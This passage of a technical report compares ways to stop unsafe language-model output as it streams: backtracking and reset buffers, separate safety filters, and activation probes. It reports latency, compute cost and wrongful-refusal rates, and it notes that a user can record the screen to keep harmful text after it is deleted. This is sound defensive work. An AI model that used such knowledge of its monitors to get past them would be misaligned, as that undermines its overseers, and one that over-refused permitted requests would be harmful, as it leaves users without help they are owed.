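The public has already seen the third option in DeepSeek's chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked about Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began typing out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and wrote "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." This was political censorship, not trained self-correction, but the two would look much the same on screen. After a spurious backtrack, the user might reasonably wonder what was wrong with the deleted text.

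Deleting text from the screen works better against accidental harm than against attackers. A 70-token passage takes 1.4 seconds to write, and someone reading four words per second gets through about six words in that time, so an insulting sentence might be gone before the user reaches it. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon can record the screen or save the incoming data, and still have the text after it is deleted.

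If the model corrects itself only in hidden reasoning, users don't see text disappear, but the model can't take anything back once the answer has begun. This approach also stops working if the product displays the reasoning, because the reasoning is then streamed too.

### The output handler

In RLBF, the local method that Sel and colleagues designed, an output handler (software between the model and the user) carries out each deletion. They say that "a small buffer" lets the handler correct text in nearly real time, but they don't give the buffer's size.

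In one simple version, each new token would go into the buffer and, once the buffer is full, push the oldest token out to the user. When a category token arrives, the handler stops releasing text, reads the count, deletes that many tokens from the end of the buffer and lets it refill. If the buffer holds 70 tokens and the handler deletes 20, the user never sees the deleted sentence, but the stream pauses for a little under half a second at 50 tokens per second.

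The deleted text stays in the model's context, so when the user sends another message, the operator has to choose whether to give the model the original answer or the cleaned one. If the model gets the cleaned answer, the stored cache no longer matches from the deletion onwards, and the hardware has to process the later text again. This is fairly quick because a model can read many tokens in one pass. Keeping the original avoids this work but leaves the unsafe sentence in the conversation, where a user could ask the model to repeat it.

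### How long does the buffer have to be?

Holding *B* tokens at *v* tokens per second delays the first word by *B/v* seconds. If the model then deletes *X* tokens, the number that the user has already seen is

**X − B, or zero if X is no larger than B**

| Buffer | Delay at 25 tokens/s | Delay at 50 tokens/s | Delay at 200 tokens/s | Shown of a 20-token passage | Shown of a 70-token passage | Shown of a 300-token passage |
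|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 0.1 s | 0 | 50 | 280 |
| 70 tokens | 2.8 s | 1.4 s | 0.35 s | 0 | 0 | 230 |
| 300 tokens | 12 s | 6 s | 1.5 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The buffer delays the start of an answer but not the end, because the handler can release the remaining text as soon as the model finishes. A 25-token refusal never fills a 70-token buffer, so the whole refusal appears at once after half a second.

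The average RLBF correction seems to delete around 70 tokens, but with a 70-token buffer, users would still see part of the text removed by longer deletions. As an illustration, if deletion lengths followed an exponential distribution with that average, a 20-token buffer would fully hide 25 per cent of deletions, a 70-token buffer 63 per cent, and a 300-token buffer nearly 99 per cent. When a deletion is longer than the buffer, the operator has to choose between deleting text from the screen and ending the answer with an apology.

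Late detection also increases *X*. A 10-token insult that the model notices 60 tokens late needs the same buffer as a 70-token one.

Answers to plainly harmful requests may need much longer buffers. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) labelled about 12,700 harmful answers to harmful prompts. The answers averaged 21 sentences, of which 46 per cent were harmful, and the harmful words were spread fairly evenly through each answer. A model that detected the harm only near the end of such an answer would have to delete most of it. But many of these answers came from a model with its safety training removed, and a self-correcting model should usually stop sooner.

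### Why a reset needs a longer buffer

Because a reset reaches back to the first word, the buffer it needs grows with every token the model writes.

The guide to staff training, for example, goes wrong after 1,000 tokens, when the model writes a 20-token sentence insulting older workers. With a 300-token buffer, local backtracking removes the sentence before anyone sees it, but a reset at the same point makes about 720 harmless tokens disappear from the screen. To prevent that at 50 tokens per second, the service would have to hold back the guide for more than 20 seconds.

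Many resets come much earlier. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average discarded draft on harmful prompts may have been only about 40 tokens long, and one was just "Sure," which a buffer of a few tokens would have hidden. An operator could hold back the first 70 tokens, then release them and use a logit bias to block resets for the rest of the answer. No displayed text would vanish, but the model could no longer reset after a later mistake. That could matter a good deal, since blocking mid-answer backtracking in RLBF raised the share of unsafe answers from 1 to 7 per cent.

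Regular safety labels make it easier than backtracking does to decide when streamed text can be shown. A backtracking model never marks its text as safe, so the handler can only estimate when a correction has become unlikely. With Safety Reflection Pretraining, the model labels each segment of up to 100 words, and the service can hold a segment until its label arrives. A full segment takes about 2.6 seconds to generate at 50 tokens per second. If the label is "unsafe", the service drops that segment and the answer stops.

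### What providers offer

Large cloud providers already let customers choose whether to hold text until it has been checked or show it as it is written. Their systems check the text with separate filters, but the choice is the same as with self-correction.

According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure OpenAI by default buffers text, checks it and releases it in chunks. Customers can switch to an "Asynchronous Filter", which shows text immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft promises to report a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the customer's application has to remove what it has already displayed. A thousand characters is roughly 250 tokens, or 5 seconds of writing at 50 tokens per second. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the faster mode for uses like internal development tools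 and creative writing.

Amazon's cloud service has the same two modes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that the asynchronous mode may show inappropriate text before the scan finishes, and that the service then blocks only later chunks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default checking interval of 50 characters. That is about 12 tokens, or a quarter of a second of writing, so the buffer can be short if the filter can detect a problem from so little text.

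Some developers find even the default buffering annoying. AI SDK's help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes text from Azure arriving slowly and "in big chunks", and includes users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter. Switching makes the product feel faster only because it lets unchecked text reach the user.

Checking an answer as it is written needn't add much delay. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hold back each sentence while a small guard model checks it and the main model writes the next one. In their simulation of 160-token answers split into 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 milliseconds, pausing the main model for every check added 576 milliseconds to the whole answer. Overlapping the checks with the writing added 36 milliseconds at speeds of 20 to 160 tokens per second, and 102.5 milliseconds at 320, where the main model writes a chunk faster than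 the guard can check one.

Those figures measure how much later the answer finishes. The reader still sees nothing until the first sentence is complete, which takes half a second if the sentence is 10 tokens long and the model writes 20 tokens per second. The guard may also need more than one sentence to judge an answer. On the researchers' test set, it flagged 55 per cent of unsafe answers at the first sentence and 90 per cent by the second. For the other 45 per cent, the first sentence would already have been on the screen, though it may well have been harmless.

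### Do users mind waiting?

Research on waiting is mixed, but older studies of computer systems suggest that people keep their train of thought through a delay of about 1 second and lose attention after about 10. By that standard, a 70-token buffer at 50 tokens per second adds a tolerable delay of 1.4 seconds, while holding back a 400-word answer until it is complete takes about 10 seconds, which is too long.

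But a fast start can make an answer seem worse. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people worked with a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began to reply. People in the 2-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. Many participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking, although some of the longer waits caused frustration. The delay didn't affect how often people sent prompts, but they had set tasks to finish and couldn't leave if they lost interest.

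Some ordinary users leave when answers are slow. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. When heavy traffic slowed the first exchange, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by 1.3 percentage points for each doubling of the wait, from a base rate of roughly 22 per cent. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of waits. The delayed answers also took longer to finish, whereas a buffer delays only the start, so a short buffer probably discourages fewer people from continuing.

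The same study suggests that showing a held answer all at once may make people rate it lower. The site sometimes replayed a stored answer in a fraction of a second instead of streaming a new one. Identical text won 57 per cent of its decisive votes when streamed and 29 per cent when replayed, and voters more often called the replayed version superficial or incorrect. The replays appeared without a wait, usually beside an answer that was still streaming, so the effect might be smaller for a held answer in an ordinary chat. Still, a service that holds an answer could easily release it gradually once the model has finished.

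Showing text more slowly than the model writes it can also replace the initial wait. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second but the screen shows only 10, which is still nearly twice a normal reading speed. After two seconds, the service has 80 tokens that the reader hasn't seen, without having delayed the first word. An early mistake could still reach the reader, and the 400-word answer would take 52 seconds to appear instead of 10, which would irritate anyone who wanted to skim it. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated text highest when it appeared slightly faster than they could read, which gives some reason to think readers wouldn't mind the slower display too much.

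### Speech

A voice assistant can't delete what it has said. If the model replaces "He is smart and confident" with "They are smart and confident" after the assistant has spoken the first version, the listener hears both.

Fortunately, a voice speaking 150 words per minute gets through just over three tokens per second, so a model writing 50 tokens per second is soon far ahead. After two seconds, the model has written 100 tokens and the voice has spoken six or seven. Even with no added delay, the voice would start a 70-token passage before the model finished writing it only if the passage began within about the first five tokens of the answer.

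The margin is much smaller on a slow device. Sel and colleagues' estimates for phones and other small hardware imply speeds of about 7 to 15 tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second, any 70-token passage that began within the first 35 tokens would be partly spoken before the model withdrew it.

Holding 70 tokens before speaking would prevent this, but it takes 7 seconds on the slow device and 1.4 on the fast one. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 people preferred the agent with a 1.5-second delay, and 33 disliked the one with a 6.5-second delay. The buffer is therefore practical for a voice assistant on a fast server but probably not for one running on a phone.

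These calculations assume that the model writes text and other software reads it aloud. A model that produces sound directly may generate it only slightly faster than it plays, which would leave little time for corrections. Yu and colleagues note that such output is also harder to check, because sound has no explicit sentence boundaries at which to check it. They leave the problem to future work.

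### Programs that read the answer

A program can act on streamed text far faster than a person can read it. Suppose a coding assistant writes a command that deletes a folder, then backtracks. If the program receiving the text has already run the command, removing the words from the screen doesn't restore the folder.

Ordinary streaming also gives the program little help in withdrawing text, because each message only adds to the end. OpenAI's interface can finish a stream with the reason "content_filter", which indicates that the filter left something out, but not which earlier text, if any, the program should discard.

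Microsoft's asynchronous mode is more useful here because it sends, alongside the text, a marker showing how far the filter has finished checking. The marker never moves backwards, so a program could display new text immediately but act only on text behind the marker. In a sample exchange from the documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". When the filter stops the stream, the marker is at character 65 and the text under review extends to character 1,056. A program following this rule would have displayed much of the song but acted on almost none of it.

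An RLBF handler could send a similar marker that trails the newest text by the length of the buffer, as long as it blocked any deletion that went back past the marker. If the model can reset at any time, the marker would have to stay at zero until the answer was complete, so a program that acts on the text would gain nothing from streaming.

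## Is self-correction cheaper than a separate safety filter?

Resets and short safety labels usually take less computation than a separate filter that checks every answer. But an operator can use about as little computation by having a tiny detector monitor the main model's internal activity and running a filter only when something looks suspicious. No published study seems to compare trained self-correction with these alternatives on the same model and prompts, so the comparison relies on calculations from separate measurements.

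A safety filter is a second model that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. Another kind of detector, usually called a probe, is far smaller than such a filter. It estimates whether the conversation is harmful from activations, the thousands of internal numbers that the main model computes for every token.

### Computation and memory

Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so the computation a filter adds depends on its size relative to the main model. A filter with 8 billion weights that reads every token adds about 11 per cent to the computation of a model with 70 billion weights, but doubles the computation of a model its own size. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

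A probe adds almost no arithmetic, because the main model has already computed the activations it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

With self-correction, the main model writes the extra tokens, so each one takes more computation when that model is larger. The table shows the estimated added computation for a 520-token answer. The estimates assume a filter with 8 billion weights, resets that discard 100 tokens in 1 per cent of answers, and a probe that, like Anthropic's, sends 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the filter.

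| Design | Main model with 8 billion weights | Main model with 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Regular safety labels (24 tokens) | 5% | 5% |
| Safety reasoning before the answer (200 tokens) | 38% | 38% |
| Filter on everything | 100% | 11% |
| Probe, then filter if needed | 5.5% | 0.6% |

The share of computation a filter adds therefore shrinks as the main model grows, while the share for self-correction doesn't. The figure for resets is the least certain, since it depends on how often a model resets on ordinary requests. The table may also overstate the computation a filter needs, because a filter can read a stretch of finished text in one pass, which uses a chip much more efficiently than writing one token at a time. On harmful requests, a filter can save computation by stopping unsafe answers early. Yu and colleagues found that this saved an average of 64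 to 451 tokens, depending on the test set.

A filter also needs memory for its own weights. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, added about 140 gibibytes and occupied a second H200 chip, while an activation-based detector added about 5 gibibytes. Most of the 140 is probably space the software reserved in advance, because even a version with 12 billion weights needs only about 24 gigabytes to store them.

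A filter that needs little arithmetic can still add a noticeable delay. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with about 16 million weights, one five-hundredth as many as the Qwen3-8B model it monitors. In tests on one Nvidia A800, a variant of the A100, with a single request at a time, a 1,024-token answer took 21.7 seconds with the detector and 19.3 without it, an increase of 12 per cent. The detector runs several small steps on each token before releasing it, which probably explains most of the delay. A simpler probe should add less.

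### Which checks make the user wait

A self-correcting model generates its labels, discarded passages and safety reasoning one token at a time, in the same sequence as the answer, so they all add delay. A separate filter can run on another chip while the model generates the answer, which requires more hardware but may add no delay.

| Check | Can start | Must finish before |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the request | When the request arrives | The first text appears |
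| Streaming filter on the answer | When the model has written a piece of text | That piece appears |
| Filter on the complete answer | When the model has finished | Any of the answer appears |
| Probe on the answer | When the main model has processed a token | That token appears |

(The last column assumes that the operator never shows unchecked text.)

None of the three filters tested in *HE-Guardrail* added any delay. But the test released each 200-token answer only after it was fully written, so each filter had that whole time to finish. A service that streams from the first word gives a request filter much less time.

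A filter that handles many answers at once can also look faster than it is. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that checks every token, and reports a time of 0.37 milliseconds per token when it monitors 64 answers on one H100. That figure is the time for a round of checks, 23.7 milliseconds, divided by the 64 answers. Since each round checks one token per answer, the filter can keep up with only about 42 tokens per second in each answer. A model writing 50 per second would have to wait for it, unless the filter checked several tokens of each answer at once.

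Filters that write out their reasoning are much slower than those that don't. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes ARBITER, which writes one argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then weighs them. On one H100, with 500 prompts from a safety test set called WildGuardMix, ARBITER took an average of 0.664 seconds per prompt, while a filter without reasoning took 0.067 seconds. If ARBITER ran alongside a chatbot that would otherwise start replying after 0.2 seconds, it would delay the reply by nearly half a second. If the chatbot thought for five seconds before replying, ARBITER could finish in that time without adding any delay.

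Times from different papers are hard to compare. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that GuardReasoner-8B, an earlier reasoning filter, takes 792 milliseconds, while *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports 4,408 for the same filter. Each paper also presents a faster filter that reasons in internal numbers instead of words, and these take 57 and 342 milliseconds respectively. Filters may not need to reason. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small filter that doesn't reason performed about as well as a far larger one that does, though the tests may have been too easy to show a benefit from reasoning.

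### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published some of the most useful figures, because they cover both computation and refusals on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) with one filter on the request and another on the answer, both made from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a random sample of Claude.ai queries, they estimated that the filters added 23.7 per cent to the model's computation. They based the estimate on the cost of each token, not on timings from particular hardware.

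On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that this rise was not statistically significant. In a separate test, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

These filters looked only for help with chemical weapons. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the wrongful-refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74 per cent. An early prototype, designed to be as hard to break as possible, refused about 44 per cent. Trained self-correction usually covers many more kinds of unsafe content, so comparing its over-refusal rate with the 0.38-point rise would unfairly favour the filter.

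Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation the filters needed. They first replaced the pair with a single filter that reads the answer together with the request. This filter was harder to break but took more computation. They then put a smaller filter in front of it, and later replaced the smaller filter with a probe.

| System | Computation, relative to the older pair of filters | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
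|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One filter that reads both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Smaller filter, then larger filter | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

(The last three weakness rates come from only two, five and one discoveries, so the differences between them could be due to chance.)

The 3.5 per cent is a share of the older filters' computation, not the main model's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the final system would add roughly 1 per cent to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That fits the earlier estimate, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 per cent is about 0.8 per cent. Neither source names the hardware.

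The researchers measured the 0.05 per cent refusal rate on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by running the system in the background on its traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. Sonnet 4.5 takes less computation to run than Opus 4.0, so the same system would probably add more than 1 per cent to its computation. Some of the flagged queries may have deserved a refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower than 0.05 per cent.

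Anthropic describes the 0.05 per cent refusal rate as an 87 per cent drop from the original system, but that figure comes from comparing the rate with the 0.38-point rise measured in 2025. In the newer comparison, the older pair refused 0.073 per cent, so the drop was only about a third.

Rates in some fields may also be much higher than the average. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

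### Calling the expensive filter only when needed

Like the adaptive self-checks described earlier, two-stage checking saves computation on harmless requests, because most conversations never reach the larger of the two filters. Suppose the larger filter uses one unit of computation per exchange (a request and its answer), and a service handles 100,000 exchanges. The other rates below come from Anthropic's systems, where the smaller filter used about a third as much computation as the larger one.

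| Arrangement | First stage | Exchanges sent to the expensive filter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive filter on everything | None | 100,000 | 100,000 units |
| Smaller filter first | 33,333 units | 10,000 | 43,333 units |
| Probe first | Almost nothing | 5,500 | About 5,500 units |

The smaller filter cuts computation by 57 per cent, and the probe cuts it by about 94 per cent. The system needs about an eighth as much computation with the probe as with the smaller filter, which matches the published result.

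In Anthropic's system, the second stage also prevents most of the probe's false alarms from becoming refusals. The probe flagged 5.5 per cent of traffic, but the full system refused only 0.05 per cent, so more than 99 per cent of the flagged exchanges went ahead.

Probes are often less accurate than the best separate monitors. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical problems. The probes used about a millionth of the computation of separate language models. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43 per cent of these conversations, compared with 55 per cent for the best separate model.

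Kramár and colleagues built a similar system to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their software relies on the probe's score when it is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers redesigned the probes.

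### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) comes closest to comparing safety training with a filter on equal terms. Qwen3Guard is a family of filters from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its streaming version runs beside the main model and checks every token. To reduce false alarms, it flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row.

The team tested two ways to make Qwen3-4B safer. One used a non-streaming Qwen3Guard filter during reinforcement learning, with a reward for answers that were both safe and helpful. The other left the model unchanged and ran a 4-billion-parameter streaming filter beside it, using the CARE system to roll back unsafe text and try again. The original model has the same safety scores in both experiments, so both almost certainly used the same test prompts, 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless ones from WildJailbreak. A larger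 Qwen model judged the answers.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, reasoning off | Safe, reasoning on | Average added wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 43.8% | None |
| After safety training | 86.5% | 83.4% | None from a filter |
| With streaming filter and rollback | 85.7% | 72.0% | 70 tokens with reasoning off, 101 with it on |

With reasoning off, self-correction training and a separate filter were about equally safe, but the filter roughly doubled the weights in memory and added a wait of about 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second. The average wait on ordinary traffic should be much shorter, since nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful. With reasoning on, training was clearly safer, but accuracy on the GPQA science questions fell from 55.9 to 51.2 per cent. A filter avoids that kind of loss because it leaves the main model's weights unchanged.

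Still, neither version tests trained self-correction, because the safety training rewarded safe answers without teaching the model to backtrack, and the other version used a separate model to decide when to roll back.

The report doesn't give the rollback version's refusal rate. Yu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-weight streaming filter on safe answers from five safety test sets, and it wrongly flagged between 3.8 per cent (on XSTest) and 15.3 per cent (on Safe-RLHF) of them. Everyday answers should trigger fewer false alarms. The Qwen team gives the streaming filter's speed only relative to the non-streaming version and doesn't name the hardware, so the speed can't be converted into seconds.

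### What each approach can't do

A filter can block an answer or stop it partway, but it can't write the rest. If a guide to staff training contains one insulting sentence, a filter alone has to withhold the sentence and everything after it, or let the whole guide through. Rollback avoids this by sending the main model back to try again, up to five times in the Qwen team's setup. A model trained with the backtracking method of Sel and colleagues can delete the sentence and continue on its own.

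Self-correction is harder to update than a separate filter. If a developer decides that a new kind of request is dangerous, it must train the main model further and retest its helpfulness and reasoning. A logit bias can make existing corrections more or less frequent, but it can't add a new rule. With separate filters, Sharma and colleagues can edit the written rules, generate new examples from them and retrain only the filters. If a filter works from a prompt, the operator may only need to edit that prompt.

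A probe falls between self-correction and a separate filter. Training one takes little computation, and McKenzie and colleagues improved theirs with as few as 32 examples from the setting where they planned to use it. But a probe is trained on one model's activations, so a new main model needs a new probe, while a separate filter can often stay in place.
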